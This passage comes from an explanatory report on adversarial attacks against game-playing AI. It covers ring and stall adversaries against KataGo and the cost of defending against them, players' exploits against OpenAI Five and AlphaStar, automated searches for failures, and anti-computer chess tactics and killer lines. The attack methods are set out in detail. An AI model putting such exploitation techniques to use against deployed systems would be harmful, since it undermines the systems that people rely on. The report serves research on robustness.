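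The other adversary started from the finished cyclic-adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 5% at 4,096. The researchers call it the stall-adversary because it passes on its first few turns. When it plays Black, the victim could pass too and win immediately because of White's bonus, but a KataGo setting prevents this. With the setting switched off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that further training would have produced a different ring attack.

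Both adversaries used 600 visits against a victim with 512, so they might have won only because they looked further ahead. To check this, the researchers reduced the adversaries' search. With 64 visits, the atari-, stall- and gift-adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games against their victims. Without any search, they won between 13% and 29%.

Iterated training therefore seems to have made the final victim much harder to attack at high visits for an attacker starting without the intermediate victims. But the ninth adversary's results show that ring attacks could still succeed at high visits. It had trained against the victim only up to 512 visits, the same limit as the atari- and stall-adversaries, so the researchers cannot explain why its method works at 65,536 visits and theirs do not. The atari-adversary's progress had slowed when the researchers stopped training it. It might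 have improved no further, or it might have improved suddenly, as the original cyclic-adversary did after a long period of slow progress.

### What attack and defence cost

The table gives each adversary's share of compute, which is its total training compute as a percentage of its victim's. An adversary's total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it was built on. The final victim's total includes the compute used to train the adversaries it had trained against.

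| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
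| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
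| Final victim of the nine rounds | Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Stall | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training than Wang and colleagues do, so they put the original adversary's share at 10% instead of 14%.

Blocking a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, about 1% of the compute already used to train KataGo. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the victims.

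Most of this difference comes from the number of training steps. The adversaries needed 3,587 million steps, 14 times the victims' 256 million, while each adversary step took only about 30% more compute. This makes sense because the victim already plays Go extremely well and faces an opponent that keeps repeating one trick. The adversary has to find a new trick after its old one has stopped working, and it rarely wins until it does. Its curriculum also takes more compute as the victim searches more.

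Some of the compute used to train the adversaries was avoidable. In round four, the researchers used about 420 GPU-days to train the adversary against easier versions of the victim, a stage they later thought they could have skipped. They also trained the ninth adversary only as a test, and did not train any victim against it. Without these two items, the adversaries would still have taken about 13 times as much compute to train as the victims.

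A defender who wants to block attacks before anyone uses them has to find them as well as train against them, so the ratio of 18 to 1 does not necessarily favour the defender. An attacker needs only one attack that works. KataGo's developers avoided much of the work of finding attacks because the researchers gave them the attacks.

It is less clear how much more computing a new attack needed after retraining. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the research, says that finding new attacks took more computing than attacking an undefended KataGo. The best evidence comes from the atari-adversary. After 1,401 GPU-days, it won 4% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 94% against an undefended victim after 1,206 GPU-days. At 256 visits, however, the atari-adversary was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, earlier than the original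 adversary had reached that level.

An attacker who already has an old adversary can do much better. Fine-tuning the big-adversary took less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it beat. It won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous-adversary, which had about four times as much fine-tuning from the same starting point. Luck and the choice of curriculum can therefore matter as much as how well the victim is defended.

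Tseng and colleagues also ask whether an ordinary player could save the games that KataGo loses, if someone told the player when to take over. The player could do so against all of these attacks, so none of the retrained networks is robust by this standard. Against most of the ring attacks, the player could capture the small group inside the ring in time. Against the gift attack, the player would keep the two stones.

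More search does not make up for the remaining weakness. To beat the strongest adversaries reliably, the retrained networks need more search visits than they need to beat a copy of themselves that uses 512 visits.

### Could enough examples close the gap?

Because blocking a known attack takes so little compute, Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it on a large enough collection of attacks. This would require a much more efficient way to find varied attacks, or a program that learns more from each one. They also suggest training methods that use many different opponents, or letting the program keep learning while people try to exploit it.

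Wu is more doubtful about adding examples. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations to cover. The groups involved can have different numbers of liberties, shared or separate, and eyes of different sizes. There may be ko fights, and three or four groups may be racing to capture one another. A network can learn most of these cases and still fail when an unusual combination appears in a large enough ring.

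Wu also gives an example of a rule of thumb that fails for rings. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls at least two, the eye is usually false, meaning that the stones around it are not securely connected and the owner may eventually have to fill it in. But in a shape called a two-headed dragon, the group forms a ring, which connects the stones the long way round. Its two eyes look false but work as real ones, so the group lives. The shape can fool people too, but they usually understand it once someone explains it. Wu thinks a neural network needs many varied examples to become mostly correct.

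The results so far fit Wu's view better. After nine rounds and many kinds of ring, the final victim still lost to another variation. But nine attacks is a small number, and each adversary was developed from the one before, so they may have covered only a narrow range. The experiment does not rule out that thousands of more varied attacks would be enough.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

Tseng and colleagues chose the May 2024 network because it was KataGo's strongest network of the older size. A stronger network, the first of a larger design, had just been released, but they would have had to update their own software to attack it.

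KataGo has changed a lot since then. Its training site, KataGo Distributed Training, lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026, both by outside contributors. The first official release to support transformers came out in July, and the training run began switching its self-play to transformers in late August. By late 2026, the run had produced more than 106 million training games, and its highest-rated network was a transformer.

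Nobody appears to have published results from an adversary trained against any of these newer networks, so their exploitability is unknown. The site's ratings do not measure it, because they come only from games between KataGo's own networks.

Switching to transformers is unlikely to have removed the weakness by itself, since Tseng and colleagues' own transformer lost to ring attacks. But that program had no training on ring positions and was much weaker than KataGo, so its losses are little evidence about a transformer trained on KataGo's full range of games.

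The known adversaries would probably do badly against the new networks if the developers have kept the ring positions in training. A new adversary would be a much harder test. Researchers trained new adversaries against three successive retrained versions of KataGo, and each won a large share of its games at 4,096 visits. A fourth attempt would most likely find another ring that works, although the training games would require more computation with larger networks.

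## What did players find against OpenAI Five and other video-game programs?

People have found flaws in strong video-game programs without training an adversary, by playing them many times and sharing what worked. OpenAI twice invited the public to play against its Dota 2 programs. In 2017, players beat the first program with several simple tricks. The second lost only 42 of 7,257 games in 2019, but one team won ten of those 42.

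In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Computer-controlled troops called creeps march from each base along three lanes guarded by towers. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

Some Dota 2 tournaments include a one-on-one format, which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot that learned this format by self-play and beat a series of professionals in August 2017. The bot won 10–0 against Arteezy, a top player, and 6–0 the next day against Sumail, the leading one-on-one player. Sumail called it unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

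OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the game's world championship, and let players try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

- The player goes behind the bot's towers and gets its creeps to give chase as soon as they appear. After several repeats, dozens of creeps are following the player around the map, and the bot's undefended tower slowly falls.
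- The player buys two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which make their hero much faster than the bot's at the start. This gives them a quick first kill, and they have to use the lead to get a second.
- The player kills the bot at the very start by landing three to five damaging spells in quick succession. This takes a lot of skill. The players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, when 58% of all players were below 3,000.

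Luring the creeps is the tactic most like the attacks on KataGo, because it works without outplaying the bot in a fight. The other two tactics are aggressive openings that the bot handled badly, but they still required a skilled player. OpenAI does not say how many wins there were, so it is unclear how reliable any of the three was. According to Kollortz (2019), in *Open AI Five*, a professional first beat the bot by normal play on 7 September, less than a month after the bot's run of victories.

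OpenAI had already fixed one weakness during the championship. A professional called Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He drew the bot into a fight that it would normally have won, and then healed. The bot had never encountered an early wand because OpenAI chose which sets of items could appear in training and had not included this one. The developers added it and continued training.

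Self-play corrected another problem without this kind of help. Two days after Pajkatt's win, a new version kept losing health at the start of its games. It had learned to bait its opponent into attacking, which worked against other copies of the bot. Unlike the early wand, the baiting came up in self-play, so the bot learned to counter it with more training.

OpenAI thought it could fix the three public exploits the way it had fixed the wand problem, but it turned to the five-player game instead. It regarded such tactics as ordinary play in that game and wanted a program that could handle strange situations in general.

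### OpenAI Five loses, then beats the champions

OpenAI Five controls each of its five heroes with a copy of the same network. When OpenAI introduced the program in June 2018, it explained that the program started learning from random play and does not use search to look ahead. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it trained over ten months, playing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. The final program could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Hand-written rules made some of its decisions, such as which items to buy. The developers randomised the heroes and items in training to prepare it for a wider range of human play.

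In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals. According to OpenAI (2018), it lost the third after the audience picked its heroes to try to make it lose.

Later that month, OpenAI Five lost two games at The International, one to the professional team paiN Gaming and the other to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Six days earlier, OpenAI had begun training it under a new rule, which replaced its five invulnerable couriers, the units that bring items to heroes, with one that opponents could kill. OpenAI did not blame the new rule and thought the program mainly needed more training.

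These defeats were single games against excellent players, so they are weak evidence of a repeatable exploit. But observers had begun to notice habits that later opponents could use. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes the program failing to chase invisible heroes and placing wards, which reveal part of the map, in useless spots. When a spell blocked one hero's path, the hero stood still. After the losses at The International, The Wire observed that the program's heroes seemed to avoid splitting up.

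By April 2019, OpenAI Five had trained with eight times as much compute as the 2018 version and won 99.9% of games against it, OpenAI (2019) reports. On 13 April, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OG had chosen heroes to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*.

In an interview that Irpan (2019) quotes, OG's N0tail said that his team would start winning more against OpenAI Five within ten games and would win very reliably if they could play 50. His teammate JerAx said in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI* that they had been wrong to fight the program five against five. He said that against a stronger human team, they would have split up and attacked different parts of the map.

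JerAx also doubted OpenAI Five's estimate, during the first game, that it had a 95% chance of winning. He thought the figure described its chances against itself, not against humans. KataGo's confidence before it loses a ring of stones also comes from self-play. But OpenAI Five won that game, so its estimate may have been reasonable.

### The Arena

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April, partly to find out whether anyone could beat it reliably. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games in competitive mode. The program won 7,215 of them (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42.

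The wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some before play began. Without these, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports the 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate, which includes the abandoned games.

The program did not change during the event. On Reddit, OpenAI team member nadipity relayed a colleague's explanation that the team had exported a frozen copy a few days earlier. The original kept training against itself, but the team did not plan to switch to a newer version. They could have trained it on the human games, but expected these to make little difference among millions of self-play games.

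Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Niklas Högström, who encouraged other players by pointing out that the humans were still learning, while the bots had stopped. Players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and the chat service Discord. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, got the first human win after 459 games, beating the program in about 45 minutes. Vice reported a running total during the event, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* later gave the number of human wins in the first 1,000 games. These figures and the final record show the humans' success rate at each stage.

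| Games | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Next 932 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Last 5,325 | 33 | 0.6% |

One of the first nine wins was doubtful, because the leaderboard credited it to a single player after only seven minutes. Shared knowledge does not seem to have raised the success rate much after about the first day. Many teams may not have known the best methods, or may have lacked the skill to use them. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI put the 95th percentile at about 5,000.

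Very few teams won repeatedly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row, which can't be right if the paper's totals of 42 losses and 29 winning teams are correct. Those four teams would have won 19 games, leaving only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams. With ten wins for one team, at most four others can have won more than once, so most of the losses were single upsets.

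### How one team won ten in a row

According to ONE Esports, the players behind the ten-game streak avoided team fights and attacked different lanes, a tactic called split-pushing. They also killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach the players' base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the program could not easily finish the game even when it was stronger.

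The team used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and get away. Its players bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the program's Ancient was exposed, they could destroy it quickly because the program was slow to defend it.

Self-play helps explain why this worked. The program was extremely good at coordinated fights, but it usually played against a copy that fought the same way, so it had little practice against a team that refused to fight and won by attacking buildings. One of its developers suggested in the Reddit session that training only against itself had also made it misjudge how strong a five-hero attack would be against humans.

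Another explanation is that OpenAI did not train all of the program's behaviour. Developers wrote the rules for when it bought wards, and the network did not receive everything a human player could see. For example, it could not detect the area covered by some damaging spells, so its heroes walked in and left only after taking damage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, acknowledged that training could not improve the scripted parts but thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

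The developers had tried to create useful situations that were rare in self-play. They varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster, so that the program would kill it more often and learn that doing so was worthwhile. This helps only with situations the developers think of in advance, as with KataGo's ring positions. OpenAI retired the program from competition after the Arena, so nobody found out whether more training would have stopped the ten-win team.

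### What a 99.4% win rate can hide

Without the ten-win team's victories, the program would have won 99.6% of its games instead of 99.4%, so it would be hard to tell from the total alone that one team had learned to beat it. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so the streak is good evidence that this team had become the favourite, even if it had lost many games while working out its plan.

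GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, about 40 times the rate for all teams. This figure is harder to interpret because it excludes teams that never won. A team that played once and won by luck, for example, is included with a 100% win rate.

The streak resembles Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against a KataGo-based program. In both cases, people with a method could beat a frozen program that defeated nearly everyone else. But KataGo also loses to an adversary that novices can beat, whereas the people who beat OpenAI Five were mostly far better than the average player. Before the Arena ended, Brockman wondered whether someone would find an exploit that even low-ranked teams could use. Afterwards, he told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-written game bots.

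However, the Arena was a much less thorough search than the attack on KataGo. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games and could run KataGo's network on any position. The Dota players had only four days, and a normal game takes about 45 minutes. They also could not run the program themselves or test it on chosen situations, so they could easily have missed a simpler exploit.

Berner and colleagues later trained a second program, called Rerun, with the final version of their method. It used about a fifth as much compute and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If the two swapped sides equally often, OpenAI Five's exploitability is at least 48 percentage points out of a possible 50. But Rerun learned by self-play and was probably the stronger player, so its wins are not evidence of a particular flaw. The ten-win team's plan is better evidence of what OpenAI Five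 did badly, although it gives a much weaker bound on exploitability.

### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds a base and an army. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in private matches. MaNa then won a live game against a new version on 24 January 2019.

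MaNa repeatedly flew a few units to the program's base in a transport. Each time, the program brought its main army home to deal with them. MaNa withdrew, waited for the army to leave, and came back. This kept the program's army near its base while MaNa built a stronger army, which he used to win. A small group of defenders could have dealt with the raids and left the rest of the program's army free to attack. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the loss to the program's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

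MaNa had not studied this version beforehand. His earlier games were against different versions that could observe all visible areas of the map at once, while this one had to move its view around as a human does. He found the flaw during the game and used it several times because the program kept responding in the same way. One win is too little to show how often the manoeuvre would have worked. The narrower view may have made the program worse at dealing with raids, so it is unclear whether the earlier versions had the same weakness.

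### Searching for failures automatically

In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a program's weaknesses without waiting for players to find them. He tested it on TiZero, which controls a team in a football video game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is. For each area, it stores a situation that TiZero handles badly, and then looks for worse ones:

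1. It takes a stored situation and changes it slightly.
2. It estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much better another program, the reference, would do in that situation.
3. If the regret is higher than for the situation already stored for that area, the new one replaces it.

MADRID repeats this with several reference programs. Comparing against a reference helps exclude hopeless situations, where no program would do much better. MADRID also keeps a separate result for each part of the pitch, so it finds varied failures. Some of those it found for TiZero involve the offside rule. An adversary trained only to win can end up relying on one trick, as KataGo's attackers mostly did with rings.

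MADRID's search can start play from any arrangement of the ball and players, but a real opponent would have to create that arrangement during a match. Creating it can be harder than exploiting it, as seems to have been the case for KataGo's original adversary against Leela Zero. Some of MADRID's situations may be just as hard to reach against TiZero.

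## What have players found against chess engines?

People were exploiting chess programs, usually called engines, long before anyone attacked KataGo or OpenAI Five. Their methods depend on how an engine chooses its moves. A traditional engine tries sequences of moves to a certain depth and scores the position at the end of each. Most of the score is material, measured in pawns. A knight or bishop counts as about three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. The engine adds smaller amounts for advantages such as space, the part of the board a player's pawns control.

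Searching ahead and counting pieces works very well when pieces are about to capture one another, because the search reaches the captures and the count changes, but it works badly when nothing changes for a long time. Anti-computer players therefore lock the pawns against each other, which leaves few captures to calculate, and then follow a plan that takes more moves than the engine searches. For example, a search six moves deep doesn't reach the result of a ten-move plan, a limitation programmers call the horizon effect.

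In *24 February 1993*, a forum thread about an early version of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, JBNielsen describes a rapid game that the computer lost to the Danish player Svend Hamann. Deep Blue had the better position but lost its advantage within a few moves, which Hamann had not planned. Later analysis showed that it would have avoided the bad moves with a few more seconds of search.

Garry Kasparov planned for the computer in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. In the fourth game he answered the most common first move with two modest pawn moves (1.e4 c6 2.d4 d6). John Nunn explains in *(36) Comp Deep Blue* that Kasparov brought out one bishop, which he would eventually exchange, and then built a barrier of pawns on the light squares. His remaining bishop would be the useful one if the centre became blocked. He drew that game but lost the match.

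### How Nakamura beat Rybka

In 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes per player. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes its turning points:

1. **The blocked position.** Rybka, playing White, began with the Grob, a poor opening by normal standards. Nakamura did not try to punish it. He let Rybka push its pawns forward until they were completely blocked. Rybka gained space but had no way through.
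2. **The rooks.** Nakamura gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. By the usual values, each exchange cost him about two pawns. But rooks need open lines, and there were none.
3. **The pawn break.** A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As this limit approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to open the position. This was the only way to avoid a draw, and it was a serious mistake.
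4. **The finish.** Rybka was very short of time and missed a chance to set up a defence that Nakamura could not have broken. He broke through, turned most of his new pieces into bishops instead of queens as a joke, and gave checkmate on move 271.

Rybka had overvalued its space and its rooks. The third stage shows how such an error can turn a draw into a loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that Rybka scored moving its pieces back and forth at +4 while the draw was beyond its search depth, and at 0 once the search reached the draw. If it scored the pawn break at +2 because of its extra material, it would then choose the break, even if the true value was −3.

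The three-minute time limit helped Nakamura because Rybka had an average of only 0.66 seconds per move over 271 moves, so it could not search deeply. One win is also weak evidence of how often the plan worked. Copeland remembers watching Nakamura and other masters play many such games online, at first barely managing to draw. They improved by trial and error, while the engine kept making the same strategic mistakes.

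Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, passes on a reader's account of Nakamura drawing blocked positions against a computer when he was a piece or two behind. The computer was rated 3600 online and Nakamura 3300. By the Elo formula, he should have scored about 15% against it, so even a draw earned him more than three times his expected score.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a position that the stronger side can't break into, however much material it has. Engines often misjudge fortresses because the extra material is still on the board as far ahead as they search.

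An engine can misjudge a fortress and still play it correctly. The physicist Roger Penrose composed a locked position in which Black has a huge material advantage but White can draw by moving back and forth. Datta reported in *CHESS#1244*, a 2017 newspaper column, that every engine rated it as winning for Black. Yet an engine playing White would find the right moves and draw. An engine chooses a move by comparing it with the alternatives, so an error that affects every move equally does not change its choice, and an opponent can exploit only errors that do.

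Such errors still occur at the top level. Stockfish is the strongest traditional engine, although it now uses a small neural network to score positions. Its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, follows AlphaZero's method, as KataGo does. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) gives the main moves of an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish played White and rated its position as practically a certain win.

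- **Move 47.** Leela captured on the square f5 with its queen, and Stockfish took the queen with a pawn. Leela then moved a bishop to f6. White's queen and rooks now had no square from which to enter Black's position.
- **Moves 51 to 82.** Stockfish moved its rooks and queen around without making progress. Leela brought its king and knight to better defensive squares.
- **Move 83.** Stockfish began an exchange of rooks on e5 that cost it a rook overall. It was the only way to try to win, but Leela's pieces still covered every square where the queen could enter.
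- **Move 132.** The game ended in a draw.

The Spectator's columnist writes that humans can readily see this fortress, but they sometimes miss others. In a 1970 junior tournament, Arshak Petrosian took a queen that Laszlo Hazai had offered for a knight, then found that every route into Hazai's position was closed. Stockfish won the match against Leela despite its problem with fortresses.

### Winning the same game twice

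The closest chess equivalent to studying a frozen copy relied on engines repeating their moves. Most engines start from an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. Fourteen of the 16 programs at the 1977 world computer championship had one. After leaving the book, an engine calculates its moves, but it often repeats a move when given the same position and the same calculation time.

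Ban (1998), in *What to do against a learner*, explains that an opponent can lead a program that doesn't remember its losses into the same loss again. The owner of a program could do this by hand, by writing down the moves that worked, without understanding why they worked. Repeats were most reliable with a fixed time per move, because small variations in timing could make the program choose differently.

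Engine makers could do the same on a larger scale by buying a rival program, finding lines in which it went wrong, and putting those lines into their own book. People called these killer lines, or cooked books. In the mid-1990s, one critic accused the makers of MChess Pro 5 of doing this. In the critic's tally, MChess scored 19–0 against Hiarcs 3 and 13–1 against another highly rated program. MChess usually had a winning position as soon as it left its book. According to the critic, its book editor had announced the plan in 1994.

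A score of 19–0 is very unlikely without some such explanation. Even if MChess had been 200 Elo points stronger than Hiarcs, its chance of winning 19 separate games in a row would have been at most

$$0.76^{19} \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200. But if one line wins reliably, 19 wins with it are not 19 separate tests of strength. This mattered commercially, because the best-known Swedish rating list ranked programs by their games against one another. A maker with a good set of killer lines could move up the list without improving how its program played.

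Engine developers responded by making their programs store information from past games. Chess Programming Wiki's *Book Learning* describes several ways to do this, and ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* describes a similar method in a recent commercial program.

| Engine | What it remembers | What it does next time |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty | Losses, and its scores for the first ten moves after the book | Stops playing the last book move before a loss, and rates lines by whether its scores rose or fell |
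| MChess Pro | How its score changed after it left the book | Removes moves that led to worse scores and adds its own moves that led to good ones |
| RomiChess | Winning lines, whichever side played them | Plays them back for up to 90 moves per side |
| Fritz 21 | Critical positions and their scores, in a file | Repeats wins and avoids repeating losses |

Ban points out that an engine with this kind of memory can also attack, by repeating a win against an engine that doesn't learn, just as a person can. A varied opening book helps an engine defend itself, because an opponent can't be sure of reaching the prepared line. But Marty Hirsch, the author of MChess, warned that an engine's book gets narrower over time if learning only makes unsuccessful moves less likely. The engine may then do better against one opponent and worse against others.

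These methods prevent the same game from happening twice, but they don't correct the error that lost it. Ban notes that the move an engine changes is usually not the losing move, and may not be bad at all. An engine could change its third move and still lose to Nakamura's plan, because he could block the position in many ways. Similarly, attackers who exploit KataGo's ring weakness don't need to repeat a game move for move.

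### What consistency tests found

Players find errors only in positions they reach. Researchers can test any position, but they need a way to recognise an error when the engine is much stronger than they are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared pairs of positions that must have the same value. If an engine scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one. They used four checks:

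- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the score.
- **Recommended move:** playing the engine's own best move should barely change the score.
- **Mirroring:** swapping the two players' positions should leave the player to move with the same chances.
- **Rotation and reflection:** turning or flipping the board should make no difference if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

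Leela's scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. With 400 search nodes (roughly what KataGo's developers call visits), it usually passed the checks, but a few differences were very large. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

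The recommended-move check matters most for actual play because it covers moves the engine would choose. Fluri and colleagues repeated it on 400,000 positions with different amounts of search.

| Search nodes | Score changed by more than 0.1 | Score changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

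The 0.03% error rate at 400 nodes is about one position in 3,300. An engine that makes 40 moves per game would make such an error about once every 80 games if its positions resemble those in the test. At 3,200 nodes, it would make one less than once every 250 games. Leela searches far more nodes in serious matches, so such errors should be rarer still.

An opponent who searches for large errors can find more of them than random sampling does. For the rotation and reflection check, Fluri and colleagues first tried random positions, then used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and combined the positions that produced the largest differences. At 1,600 nodes, this raised the share of positions with differences above 0.5 from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. Small differences became less common, so the algorithm was finding worse errors without finding more of every size.

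Stockfish also failed all four checks at times. The researchers set it to search about 81,000 positions per move, which made it about as strong as Leela with 400. Its failures were more extreme than Leela's, but Stockfish reports a certain win much sooner, which exaggerates the differences. With its neural network replaced by hand-written scoring, the same version of Stockfish needed about 4.1 million positions to reach the same strength and was more consistent in most of the tests. Most of that advantage disappeared when it searched only 81,000, so more search seems to have helped more than better scoring.

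*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It repeated a separate 2023 study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish, but had searched only ten plies deep (five moves by each player) and included randomly generated positions. The 2025 paper got the same results under the same conditions, but found far fewer inconsistencies when it used positions from real games, deeper searches and other versions of Stockfish. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

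In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 searched 20 plies and gave one player an advantage of 0.66 pawns. When Martin and colleagues mirrored the board and swapped the colours, it gave the same player 2.17, which is normally enough to win. They traced most such differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. To save time, Stockfish skips lines that look irrelevant given what it has already found. In a mirrored position it examines the moves in a different order and so skips different lines, which they consider a feature of the search rather than a bug.

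What the error is called doesn't matter to an attacker if the engine chooses a bad move. But the attacker would have to steer the game into a position where the engine makes the error and can't search deeply enough to correct it. Neither study tested whether an attacker could do this. Many of the worst failures came from artificial positions without pawns, which rarely arise in games.

### Can people still win?

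There seems to be no documented case of a person beating a current version of Stockfish or Leela at full strength from the normal starting position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a study of a chess-playing neural network, estimates that Stockfish 17 has a rating of about 3000 when it searches only 20 plies, much less deeply than it does in a match. As a rough comparison, Carlsen, the top-ranked human, was rated 2839 at the time.

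Games with a handicap show how much has changed since Nakamura beat Rybka. In 2008, Rybka lost three games to Meyer, a player rated 2280, after starting each without one of its knights. In the forum post *Rybka (without Nb1) vs FM Meyer (ELO 2280) 0-3 (PGN)!*, M ANSARI (2008) says that Rybka repeated its moves and was predictable once a player knew the trick. In 2025, a version of Leela that its developers had tuned for this handicap played 16 fast online games without a knight against Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, and won the series 14–2.

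The two results aren't directly comparable, because Rybka had no special tuning and Nakamura had little time to think. But a missing knight is a far larger advantage than most anti-computer plans could gain, and one of the best anti-computer players still lost heavily.

A draw is a more realistic goal for a human than a win. Stockfish's game against Leela shows that it can still allow a fortress while evaluating its position as winning. But a human would have to survive until a fortress was possible, and Leela did so by playing at Stockfish's level for 46 moves. Nobody appears to have measured how often a strong player could draw this way against a current engine.

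### Why has nobody trained an adversary against Stockfish?

Nobody appears to have published an adversary trained to beat Stockfish or Leela at full search, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Chess has no known equivalent of the cyclic attack, and the exploitability of the best engines, meaning how much an ideal opponent could gain from their mistakes, is unknown.

Draws make a large difference. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so an engine can make a mistake and still have a margin before it loses. An adversary also gets only half a point for a draw. If it won 15% of its games, drew 80% and lost 5%, its score would be

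$$0.15 + \frac{0.80}{2} = 0.55$$

That is only 5 percentage points above the 50% of perfect play, compared with 47 points for the cyclic-adversary. An engine that never lost would have an exploitability of zero even if it drew every game against a beginner. So fortresses alone don't make an engine exploitable in this sense. The engine must also lose by taking risks to avoid the draw, as Rybka did.

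Search probably protects chess engines better than it protects KataGo, whose search relies on a network that misjudges rings. A chess trap usually ends in checkmate or the loss of a piece within a few moves, and an engine can search that far. In positions with seven or fewer pieces, it can also look up the result in a stored table. The consistency tests fit this explanation, since more search removed most of the errors. But the explanation applies better to Stockfish than to Leela, which examines far fewer positions and depends more on its network's evaluations. It also doesn't apply to blocked positions, where 50 moves can pass without anything happening.

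Engine developers also test constantly. Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, an open system that runs on volunteers' computers. By June 2018, it had 1,130 testers and 162 developers, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Stockfish also regularly plays engines with very different designs, so it faces a wider range of play than KataGo did in self-play. This should remove any weakness that other engines often expose, but it is much less likely to reveal one that appears only when an opponent plays strange moves that no good engine would choose.

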